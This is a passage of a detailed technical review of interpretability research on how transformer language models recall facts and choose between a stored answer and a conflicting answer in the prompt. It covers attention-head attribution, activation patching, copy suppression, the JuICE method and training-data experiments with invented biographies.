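# How language models hold conflicting answers to the same question, and which one they report

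## What it means for a model to hold two answers

A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. In the process, the weights come to encode a great deal of factual information. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a trained model puts most of its probability on "Paris", even though the prompt doesn't contain the name. A stored answer is one that a model can produce from its weights alone.

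A model can hold more than one answer to the same question, because training texts contradict each other and facts change while old pages stay online. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of who runs Amazon Web Services. A model's weights may yield Andy Jassy, while a recent document names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. A model whose training texts included both kinds of page might be able to produce either name. The reported answer is the one the model outputs under a particular prompt and a particular rule for choosing tokens. Arbitration is whatever process determines the reported answer, whether or not a specific part of the network is responsible for it.

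*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these conflicts by where the two answers come from. In an intra-memory conflict, both are stored answers. In a context-memory conflict, a stored answer disagrees with a prompt answer, which is one stated in the prompt. For example, a prompt might give London as the capital of Poland to a model that would otherwise output Warsaw. In an inter-context conflict, two passages of the same prompt disagree.

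The first two types of conflict call for different experiments. When one answer is in the prompt, an experimenter can delete it, reword it, or block its information from reaching the rest of the network. When both answers are stored in the model's weights, there is no comparable piece of text to delete. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) add in *Where Knowledge Collides* that text in the prompt also triggers its own behaviour, notably through induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. A mechanism that explains one type of conflict may not operate in the other.

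### How a fact comes out of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual starting point for how a transformer recalls a fact is Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. One of their prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

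x(new) = x(old) + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers think that MLPs hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Every layer adds to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, here the one above "by", into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

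Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers) on about 1,200 prompts per model that the model already completed correctly. They found that the models complete these prompts in three steps. First, early MLP layers add attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token, "Music". Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the final position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

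The researchers found evidence for the first step by reading the subject's vector as if it were an output. In the later layers, close to half of its 50 top-scoring tokens were words related to the subject. Switching off a run of early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. To find the order of the other two steps, they stopped the final position from attending to chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers.

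A transformer processes text from left to right, so it builds the vector at "Music" before it processes the relation. That vector therefore has to carry many attributes, most of them irrelevant to the question. Even when a fact is undisputed, the model has to select among these attributes, and it uses the relation to do so. The relation can separate an owner from a founding date, but not one owner from another. The 2023 account doesn't cover the choice between two owners, because it rests on prompts with a single correct completion.

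*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) describes roughly this three-step account as the canonical one. Later work has complicated it in several ways, two of which directly concern rival answers.

A model seems to recall a fact more by adding up several contributions than by looking up one stored answer. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and found that some attention heads raise the scores of facts about the subject, largely regardless of the question. Other heads raise the scores of answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. Some heads do both, and MLPs also raise answers of the right type. One subject head raised "basketball" even on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The correct answer usually scores highest because it is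 raised both as a fact about the subject and as an answer of the right type, but many wrong answers score not far below it. If a model had learned two different owners for the same company, both names would be raised in both ways.

The second comes from *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026), which studied questions whose answer depends on the year. "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" calls for Real Madrid, and the same sentence with 2020 calls for Juventus. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the year affected the answer by two routes. Information about the year reaches the subject tokens in the early-to-middle layers, so the vector for Ronaldo already leans towards one club, and it reaches the final position directly from the middle layers onward. Their effects add up, and most queries use both routes. The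 choice between stored answers therefore has no single location here, even though the prompt states the year.

Other revisions concern where facts are stored. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in Qwen-type models the earliest attention layers matter more for recall than the MLPs do, the reverse of the GPT pattern. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers a subject's vector must pass through before the model can produce the right answer. They searched for minimal sets, from which no layer could be removed, and fed the skipped layers activations from a different subject. The average set had about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the input embedding, often with gaps between them. For more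 than 80% of facts, a second set, generally deeper in the network, also worked. Given this evidence, it makes little sense to look for a single place where an answer is stored.

The ordering of the steps has held up better. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) measured when each kind of information starts to control the output from the final position in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The relation came first by 10 to 16 layers, or 31% to 44% of the network's depth. Agarwal warns against treating the layer numbers as universal. Most of the other results here need similar caution because they come from fill-in-the-blank sentences and from models that are small compared with current commercial systems. It is not yet known whether the results hold in larger models, or how they are affected by instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor (a base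 model) into one that follows requests.

### From logits to a reported answer

Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A with a logit of 5.0 and B with a logit of 4.2. (The numbers are invented.) The difference, 0.8, is A's margin over B. Considering only these two,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin / T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. At temperature 1, A gets 69%. At temperature 0.5 the margin counts double and A gets 83%. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token, A comes out every time, and someone who saw only greedy output would have no hint that B was close.

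If rewording the question adds 1.0 to B's logit, the margin becomes −0.2. A's probability drops to 45% at temperature 1, and the greedy answer changes to B, even though the weights are the same.

A small shift in the margin can change the greedy answer when the margin is near zero, but not when it is large. If A had led by 3.0, that rewording would have lowered its probability from 95% to 88% without changing the greedy answer. So a report that a change of wording "switched" a model's answer is not very informative unless it includes the margin. The reported answer depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding rule together, and a phrase like "the model believes A" leaves out the prompt and the decoding rule.

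Xu and colleagues list random sampling as one cause of intra-memory conflict, alongside contradictory training texts and knowledge editing (altering some weights to change a particular fact). This uses "cause" loosely, because sampling can bring out a second answer but cannot put one into the weights. As they point out, sampling can commit the rest of a reply to one answer. A model writes left to right, so once it samples the first token of answer B, everything after that builds on B.

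### Four situations that look alike

At least four different situations would lead a model to give one answer in 55 of 100 samples and a different one in the remaining 45.

A near-zero margin between a model's top two answers can mean that the model is guessing or that it has learned two incompatible answers well. A model that is guessing the birthplace of an obscure painter, for example, can still narrow the options to cities in the right country and spread its probability over a few of them. A model that has learned two answers well would give either one with high probability if it had not learned the other. The two cases should differ in the probabilities of the remaining answers. When the model is guessing, the third and fourth answers are usually not far behind the top two, whereas two well-learned answers should be much more probable than any other. This is only a rule of thumb, and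 it fails for yes-or-no questions, where a guess also has just two candidates.

Some questions have several true answers. Ronaldo did play for both clubs. Liu and Roth give the example of "What is the occupation of George Washington?", which has two correct answers because the name belongs to both the first president of the United States and a jazz trombonist born in 1907. They also cite a finding that over half of the natural questions in one open-domain collection were ambiguous in some such way. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides disagreements inside a prompt into six types (misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity), and several of these can occur without anyone being wrong. For example, "Paris" and "France" are both correct answers to where the Louvre is. When an office changes hands, whether both names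 are correct depends on the question. Jassy and Garman are both correct answers to who has run Amazon Web Services, but only one of them can be the current chief executive.

The last possibility is a single answer in two wordings, such as "NYC" and "New York City". Treating these as different answers would count agreement as conflict. To avoid this, Niwa and colleagues accepted known aliases as correct. Choe and colleagues accepted any token close enough in meaning to a listed answer, reasoning that larger models often give right answers in unexpected words. But a loose enough threshold would treat two universities in the same city as one answer, and so count a real conflict as agreement.

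### Testing whether both answers are present

The easiest test is to ask the same question many times at a temperature above zero. If both answers appear, both had appreciable probability under that prompt, but all four of the situations above are still possible. If only one appears, that is weak evidence that the other is absent, because an answer with a 1% chance per draw will be missing from 100 draws about 37% of the time.

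Paraphrasing a question tests a wider range of a model's possible answers, because each wording shifts the logits slightly. Xu and colleagues cite a 13% inconsistency rate for GPT-4 on reworded commonsense questions, and 50% to 60% consistency for older models such as BERT. These figures date from 2023 or earlier and should not be applied to current systems. They are also hard to interpret, partly because some paraphrases change the meaning of the question. The same survey notes that models learn superficial associations between phrasing and answer, so an answer that appears under one wording may come more from a word in the question than from a competing fact in the weights.

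A researcher who already has two candidate answers in mind can run the prompt once and compare their logits, even if the model would output neither. This gives the margin between them and picks up a runner-up that greedy decoding would never show. In practice people usually score only the first token of each answer, which works when the first tokens differ. Pham and colleagues built their test answers so that they would, and Niwa and colleagues threw out pairs that began alike. But every token has a logit, and a high one does not show that the model has stored that answer. "Madrid" may score highly after "The capital of France is" because the heads that Chughtai and colleagues identified raise the logits of capitals in general. A more informative test compares the candidate with other answers of the same type that nobody has ever linked to the subject.

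Cued recall avoids this problem. The experimenter adds a cue to the prompt that should bring out one answer without stating it, then swaps it for a cue to the other answer. Niwa and colleagues kept only subjects for which a model answered correctly for at least two years whose right answers differed. Before each query they put five worked examples, none of which shared its year, subject or relation, so the model could hardly have copied its answers and is unlikely to have guessed them all. Of the tests that look only at outputs, this gives the most convincing evidence that the model stores both answers. But because the cue changes the question, success shows that the model can produce each answer when cued, not that the two compete when the prompt gives no year. A plain contradiction, such as two birthplaces for one person, may also have no natural cue.

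The remaining tests examine the model's internal states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these states to recover information, such as which of two answers is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is readable at that point in the network, but not that the model uses it. Probes can sometimes read a correct answer that the model does not give. A powerful enough probe may even work out the answer itself from information that the model never combines.

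Agarwal's experiments show that information can be present in a model many layers before the model uses it to answer. He took a prompt asking for the capital of France and replaced one internal vector with its counterpart from a prompt about Japan. In the early and middle layers, swapping the vector at the country's name produced the Japan prompt's answer 90% to 100% of the time, while swapping it at the final position did so in about 2.4% of cases. In the late layers the pattern reversed. The country's identity was in the network from the start, but for much of the depth it had little effect on the final position, where the model produces its answer.

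The logit lens needs no extra training. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final conversion to logits, skipping the remaining layers. This shows how the logits of two competing answers change from layer to layer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a refinement called direct logit attribution can split a logit into the amounts that individual heads and MLPs contributed. Geva and colleagues caution that reading intermediate vectors in this way is only approximate, and less accurate in the early layers. An answer that the lens doesn't show at layer 5 may still be present in a form that the final conversion does not decode. Later layers can also overwrite an answer that the lens does show, so it may not affect the output.

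Agarwal's swap is an example of activation patching, the main way of testing for influence. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. In the Ronaldo case, copying the subject's vector from the 2010 run into the 2020 run should shift the answer towards Real Madrid. Niwa and colleagues found this pattern in all four of their models. The logit of the donor year's answer rose, the logit of the other year's answer fell, and the logits of the remaining years' answers barely moved. To check whether the vector carried only a general signal of the year, they estimated that signal from other subjects and added it instead, which reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. So the patched state distinguishes between two answers for a particular subject, which neither a probe nor the logit lens could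 have shown.

Patching can also mislead. Agarwal found that in the last few layers, states from unrelated prompts could often overwrite the answer too, so a successful late patch may mean only that the experimenter has replaced an answer already determined. Hochman and colleagues concede that the backup paths they found might never operate in an undisturbed run. Backups can also hide a component's role, because they may take over when it is disabled and preserve the answer. Different interventions can also give conflicting results. Choe and colleagues first damaged the subject's representation with noise and restored components one at a time, which pointed to early attention in Qwen-type models. When they then corrupted those same attention layers, the effect hardly shrank. They concluded that the second method had not suppressed attention properly, and a third method, which set attention's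 output to zero, gave results consistent with the first. They may well be right, but the finding depends on which intervention one trusts.

Intra-memory conflict also makes patching harder, as Pham and colleagues explain, because patching needs a donor run in which only one of the two answers is active. A prompt about the same person activates both answers, and a prompt about someone else adds that person's other attributes as noise. Pham and colleagues therefore train a second copy of the model on the same material with the contradictory texts removed, and take the donor states from that copy. This is feasible for a small model and a set of invented biographies. For a conflict that arose by itself in a web-scale training run, it would require finding every page that supports one of the answers and training again without those pages.

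## A capital city contradicted by the prompt

An experimenter can give a model a second answer to a question by putting it in the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) did this with capital cities in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. A typical prompt opens with "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question "What is the capital of Poland?" London is the prompt answer and Warsaw is the stored one. Nothing in the prompt indicates whether the opening sentence is a correction, a supposition or a mistake, so neither answer is plainly wrong. The researchers wanted to know which answer the models would give, and why.

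The researchers paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals, which produced 62,992 prompts. They tested two families of base models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and GPT-2 (up to 1.5 billion). Each model wrote a full sentence, which the researchers searched for the two city names. If the prompt says that Poland's capital is London, a reply of "Warsaw" shows that the model had stored the answer, because the prompt could not have supplied it. A reply of "London" does not show that the model chose the prompt over a stored answer, because a small model may never have learned some of the capitals on the list.

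### How often the names appear in training

Pythia suits this kind of study because its training corpus, the Pile, is public. Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and each city appears in the Pile's 210 million documents, and how often a country and a city appear in the same document. For each count, they sorted the prompts into ten groups of about 6,300. They had no access to GPT-2's training texts, so they used the Pile counts as an approximation.

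The more often a country appeared in the corpus, the more often the models gave its real capital, as expected if repetition strengthens a stored answer. But part of the trend probably comes from rarely mentioned countries for which a model had no stored answer.

The frequency of the false city also mattered. The models repeated an obscure capital such as Palikir, in Micronesia, more readily than a famous one such as Beijing, for both common and rare countries. A mechanism that only copied a word from earlier in the prompt should treat the two cities the same way. Perhaps the strong association between Beijing and China makes the models less likely to name Beijing as the capital of another country, but the experiment doesn't test that.

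Larger models gave the stored answer more often. The shift appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries and extended to rarer ones as model size increased.

### Tracing the answer to one attention head

To find which parts of the network favour each city, Yu and colleagues used head attribution, which is direct logit attribution applied to one head at a time. For each head the calculation goes like this:

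1. Run the model on the prompt and record the head's output at the final position.
2. Multiply that output by the head's own slice of the layer's output matrix. The result is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream.
3. Take the dot product of this vector with the unembedding vector for "Warsaw", the set of weights that the model uses to compute Warsaw's logit.
4. Do the same for "London" and subtract.

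Written as one expression, the head's contribution to Warsaw's margin over London is

m(head) = (vector the head adds) · (u(Warsaw) − u(London))

where u stands for a word's unembedding vector. A positive number means that the head favours the stored answer.

Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16 heads, so each prompt yields 384 of these numbers. The researchers computed them for 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered with the real capital and half with the false one. The pattern varied between batches, but some heads favoured the same answer throughout. The researchers called these memory heads if they favoured the stored answer and in-context heads if they favoured the prompt answer.

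Attribution only divides up a logit, so to test for influence, Yu and colleagues multiplied a head's value vectors, which carry the content it copies from earlier tokens, by a factor α. At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 0 the head adds nothing. When α is negative, the head adds the opposite of what it normally would.

Reversing head 7 in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4b in this way gave their strongest result. Over the full set of prompts, replies with the false city rose from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%), and replies with the real capital fell from 43% to 4%. The effect of word frequency also disappeared.

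One head in 384 sounds like a switch between memory and prompt. But if we ignore the knock-on effects in later layers, scaling a head changes the margin by

(α − 1) × m(head)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Warsaw leads by 1.5 and this head contributes 2.0 in Warsaw's favour. Silencing the head would change the margin to −0.5. Setting α to −0.7, the value that worked best on the tuning examples (an appendix gives α = −1.5 for the same head), would lower the margin by 3.4, to −1.9. Reversing any head that adds enough to the stored answer's logit could flip the output, whether or not the head has any role in arbitration. A reversed head is also in a state that never occurs when the model runs normally.

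Other evidence suggests that this head supplies geographical content and doesn't choose between sources. When the researchers decomposed its weights, many of the tokens it promotes most strongly were geographical, such as "Italian", "Greek" and "Brazil". They concluded that it does not encode an abstract notion of truthfulness. The same intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, where replies containing either of the expected answers became rarer. Another head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on the capitals but promoted no recognisable category of words.

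The intervention also changed how the model phrased its replies. The number beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of the latter continued with the false city. A reply that starts by repeating the prompt's sentence is likely to copy its ending too. Before the intervention, roughly 31% of replies named neither city, and most of these repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The share naming neither city fell to about 10%, so around a third of the gain in false capitals came from cases where the model had previously named neither.

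Pushing the model toward the real capital was harder. Boosting the memory head raised the share of real capitals only from 43% to 50%, and turning down the in-context head did no better. The researchers suggest that scaling attention alone may not be enough, since MLPs hold much of the factual knowledge. The boost was also the smaller of the two changes to the memory head. According to the appendix, it multiplied the head's contribution by 1.5, adding half the normal amount, while the opposite intervention multiplied it by −1.5, subtracting 2.5 times the normal amount. But the researchers chose each factor for its performance on the tuning examples, so a larger boost evidently did not help.

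### Suppressing a falsehood or suppressing repetition

The following year, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) pushed models much further toward the true answer in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They used CounterFact to build prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the next token should be either "Google" or "Apple". On 10,000 prompts per model, GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) favoured the true answer only 4% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B 30%. Models favoured the true answer more often when the two words were similar in meaning, particularly the larger models.

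In GPT-2 small, two heads, layer 10 head 7 and layer 11 head 10, accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution in favor of the true answer. Both attend mainly to the word "Google" in the prompt rather than "iPhone", and they lower the logit of "Google", which shifts the margin toward the stored answer, "Apple". Their contribution to the true answer's logit was below the average for their layers.

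Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight from the final position to the false word by five in each of these heads. This raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The same edit to three heads of Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. They suggest reasons why they succeeded where Yu and colleagues had not, including a wider range of topics, differently worded prompts and a more precise edit.

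They also removed both heads from GPT-2 small, and true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. This is more direct evidence about normal operation than the fivefold boost, because it shows the heads matter at their natural strength. However, it applies only to the few prompts where the model originally favored the true answer.

A head that lowers the logit of "Google" here might be responding to a falsehood, or it might lower the logit of any word the model is about to repeat. McDougall and colleagues argued for the second account in their 2023 work on copy suppression, after finding that layer 10 head 7 of GPT-2 small suppresses repetition in many kinds of text. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the two accounts in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by making the prompt true. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", a head that suppresses only falsehoods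 should not lower the logit of "Apple", however much an experimenter boosts the head.

On true prompts, boosting the heads made both models less accurate. GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time at a factor of five and less than 70% at a factor of ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a factor of ten, mostly producing "the" or "also" instead. The drop is smaller than the gain on false prompts, as expected, because the model's own recall still supports "Apple" when the heads suppress it as a repetition. Boosting randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small had little effect on false prompts at moderate factors, so the change isn't just a side effect of altering attention. The evidence for general copy suppression in these two models looks strong.

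If the heads don't recall anything, the extra true answers must come from somewhere else, often the prompt itself. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does. With the heads boosted tenfold, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. So much of what looked like recall was the model copying from the subject's name. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints, since the boost still raised true answers from about 30% to about 40% on prompts without them.

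*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), another re-examination from the University of Amsterdam, reports a more basic problem. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that a model completes correctly when the prompt contains no false sentence. But GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B for 9,137. So for almost half of the GPT-2 prompts, there was no evidence that the model would have given the true answer even without the false sentence. After filtering the data properly, Dotsinski and colleagues still reproduced the main results. Boosting the two heads raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 small from 5% to 46%.

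However, the effect depended on the prompt's subject and introductory word. Boosting the heads made true answers the majority in only three subject categories: vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecoms. The first two accounted for more than half of the original prompts, and product names in those categories tend to include the maker's name. With the heads boosted, true answers ranged from 31% when the prompt began with "Review" to 50% when it began with "Validate".

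The format of the prompt mattered most. Ortu and colleagues' prompts repeat a sentence almost to its end, which makes a model more likely to finish it the same way. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 small then gave the true answer on just under 50% of prompts, without any intervention on its heads. Rewording the prompt was about as effective as editing the network, although the two sets of prompts are not identical because the researchers filtered the questions separately. Adding the boost to the question format left only 175 false answers among 4,329 prompts, but more than 1,300 replies were neither true nor false. This too fits the idea that the heads suppress copying and do little to help recall.

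### Heads that change sides

Campregher and colleagues found that some heads favour the prompt answer for some questions and the stored answer for others, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. In Pythia-6.9B, layer 24 head 5 favours the prompt answer when the answer is a place and the stored answer when it is a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is close to zero, so a search for influential heads on mixed data would miss it.

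*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) states the idea of fixed roles most explicitly. According to *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025), the earlier paper treats memory heads and context heads as exclusive categories. Pruning the memory heads should therefore move a model toward the prompt, and pruning the context heads toward its stored answer. Jin and colleagues' method, PH3, uses activation patching on 200 examples to choose which heads to prune.

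Li and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2b with three versions of a question about a capital. One had no false information, one had a single false sentence, and one had a paragraph of coherent evidence for the false capital. They then removed the attention or the MLP in one layer at a time. Nearly every removal made the real capital less likely when the prompt had no false information, and more likely when it had the false paragraph. The results were mixed for the single false sentence.

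Part of this pattern may be trivial, because a probability near zero or one has little room to move except toward the middle, and almost any damage to the network would move it there. The results for individual heads are harder to explain that way. Li and colleagues list the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt answer in the single-sentence case. In the paragraph case, removing two of them still increased it, by 0.04 and 0.08, but removing the other two reduced it by 0.17 and 0.13. They label all four "context heads", although a head whose removal makes the prompt answer more probable is usually defined as a memory head. They conclude that influential heads contribute to both memory and context, and that the input determines which contribution dominates.

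They also found that helpful interventions can partly cancel out when combined. Under the false paragraph, the probability of the real capital was 0.03. Silencing the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and silencing the top three raised it to 0.24. Silencing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though silencing each of the ten on its own had helped. The likely reason is that later heads work on a vector that earlier heads helped to write. Silencing an earlier head changes a later head's input, so the later head may no longer do what it did when measured in the intact model.

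Their method, JuICE (short for Just Run Twice), tries to avoid this. It first selects a few heads, typically five, for which scaling the head up or down makes the desired answer more likely, or at least no less likely, in every type of conflict. Four examples are enough for this selection. The model then runs twice on each prompt. The first run is unmodified, and the method saves the chosen heads' outputs. In the second run, it adds a scaled copy of those outputs at the same heads, using a negative scale to remove their contribution. Because the saved outputs come from the unmodified run, the edits can't distort them.

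Li and colleagues show why this matters with a toy transformer of two layers, each with one head. The first head lets the model see which word preceded each token. The second head uses this to find the word to copy, but it also attends to the subject and produces the stored answer. The stored answer comes out when

exp(a_fact) × w_fact > exp(a_copy) × w_copy

where each a is the strength of the head's attention to the relevant word and each w is how strongly the head turns that word into an output. They also prove that ordinary training can produce a head with both functions, under simplifying assumptions.

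Suppose the copied answer is stronger and the toy model reports London. Both heads now look like context heads, so PH3 would remove both. But without the first head, the second can no longer find the word to copy and produces Warsaw instead, so removing it too loses Warsaw. JuICE subtracts what the second head produced in the first run, which was mainly London, and leaves the Warsaw it produces in the second run.

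The table gives the share of correct answers from Gemma-2b, averaged over six kinds of fact, including capitals, official languages and company founders.

| Method | No false information | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| PH3, using 200 examples | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
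| JuICE with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The second run adds 16 to 21 percentage points here when there is a conflict, and about 8 to 12 in Llama 2 7B. JuICE also works in the other direction, raising Gemma-2b's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% on five datasets where the model was supposed to follow the prompt. Heads that Li and colleagues chose using only capitals also worked on unrelated facts, but the head in Yu and colleagues' experiment did not transfer.

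For capitals alone, when the prompt included a false paragraph, Gemma-2b gave the correct answer 1.1% of the time without JuICE and 93.0% of the time with it. The four examples used to set up JuICE could not have supplied the world's capitals, so the correct answers must have come from the model's weights. This is good evidence that an answer can remain in the weights even when the model almost never reports it. It is weaker evidence about how the model chooses between conflicting answers, because an ordinary run doesn't include corrections from an earlier one.

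### Newer models and deprecated code

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the Pythia models from 2023, so how they handle a contradicted fact is now mostly of historical interest. The newer models in these experiments are still small by current standards, but they behave differently from the older ones in some ways.

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the main experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the true answer on 15% of prompts that began with "Redefine". They found one head that strongly favoured the false word, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only to 22%. About half of each word's final logit appeared in the last layer. The researchers leave open whether the computation is more spread out in this model or whether the logit lens fails to show where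 it happens.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested capitals again on three Llama 3 models. They defined the stored answer as whatever the model replied without the false statement, whether or not it was correct. After a plain false statement, the 1B model gave the false capital in 47.7% of replies, the 3B model in 7.6% and the 8B model in 0.5%. This continues the trend that Yu and colleagues saw in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, at least for well-known facts.

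Yet Li and colleagues found that an unmodified Llama 3 8B gave the real capital only 16.8% of the time after one false sentence, while the 8B model in Bae and colleagues' test gave its stored answer 99.1% of the time. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because Li and colleagues had a base model complete a sentence that had just appeared in the prompt with the false capital, while Bae and colleagues asked a question. The models may also have differed in tuning.

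Wording may also explain an odd result in the 1B model. It named the false capital 47.7% of the time after the plain false statement, but only 4.3% of the time after a claim that the capital had recently changed. Bae and colleagues' plain statement has the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", which a model can repeat word for word as its reply. The claim about a recent change puts the city first, so it is harder to copy.

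For questions about who had won particular Olympic events, the result was nearly the opposite. The 8B model gave the false winner in 76.7% of replies, and the 1B model did so every time. Many of these facts are obscure, and without the false statement the models may have been doing little more than guessing.

Bae and colleagues extended the test to computer code. They asked a model to solve a Python programming problem and noted which functions and operators it used. Then they asked again, falsely stating that one of these had been deprecated and removed. In another version, they added that an identical function with a new name had replaced it. They counted a reply as following the prompt if it avoided the function or operator and, in the replacement version, used the new name. The table shows the share of replies that followed the prompt.

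| False information | Llama 3 1B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 47.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Olympic winner | 100% | 95.2% | 76.7% |
| Function removed | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Operator removed | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Function replaced | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |

With code, the effect of size is reversed, so larger models do not always rely more on memory. All three models mostly kept to their usual functions, but the larger ones followed the prompt more often. Bae and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger models are better at putting the prompt first. Another possible reason is that a model only has to copy a false capital, but has to find another way to solve the problem if it avoids a familiar function. When the models did avoid a removed function, the 1B model's code was usually wrong and the 8B model's was usually right. When given information about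 a replacement, the 8B model followed the prompt more often, but a larger share of the resulting code was wrong. In another 13.8% of replies, it used both the old function and the new one.

To test whether a model's internal states reveal a conflict, the same researchers trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the first token of the reply. When trained and tested on the same type of task, the probe exceeded 99% accuracy in the last layers of the 8B model on questions and reached 100% in many layers on code. Because a probe can achieve this by picking up features peculiar to the task, they also trained it on questions and tested it on code. In most layers its accuracy was then about 50%, no better than chance. The abstract's figure of 80.65% comes from one layer of the 8B model, and the layers on either side reached 63% and 73%. In one layer of the 3B model, accuracy was 28%, so the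 pattern the probe had learned from questions usually gave the wrong answer on code. The 8B model shows some sign of a shared representation of conflict, but only in a few layers.

They also tried to change the reported answer by adding a vector along the probe's direction to the residual stream. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 12.6% over a random baseline, while the results table lists 12.6% as the overall success rate for steering the 8B model on code with a probe trained on questions. For capitals, steering the 8B model from its stored answer to the false one succeeded on 1% of prompts.

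## How training data teaches a model when to trust its memory

In the Warsaw and London experiment, models kept to the real capital more often when the country was common in their training texts. The experiment used already trained models, so it could not show which features of the texts caused this. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch and changed one feature of the training texts at a time.

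### Biographies of invented people

The models had eight layers and learned from short biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gives a date of birth, a city of birth, a university and a subject of study. The researchers generated several wordings of every fact and used different ones for training and testing, so a model could not pass a test by reproducing a sentence from its training texts. They also invented another 50,000 people and left them out of training entirely. As training went on, they repeatedly measured three things:

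- recall from memory: how often the model correctly completes a sentence about a person from the training texts, with no biography in the prompt
- use of the prompt: how often it correctly completes a sentence about a person absent from training, when the prompt contains biographies of that person and two others
- preference under conflict: how often it gives the stored answer, and how often the prompt answer, when the prompt contains a false biography of a person from the training texts

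The two preference rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also give some third answer.

### Repetition within a document

In the simplest set of training texts, each person had only one paragraph per document. Models trained on these texts learned to recall the biographies but never learned to use the prompt. The models were trained to predict the next token, and if a person's university appears only once in a document, nothing before it helps to predict it. The model can therefore reduce its errors only by storing the fact in its weights.

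The researchers then built each document by shuffling together six paragraphs, two differently worded biographies for each of three people. The model still has to recall a person's university the first time it comes up, but the second time it can also find the person's name earlier in the document and copy the university given there. Because each document mixes three people, copying whichever university came last would often be wrong.

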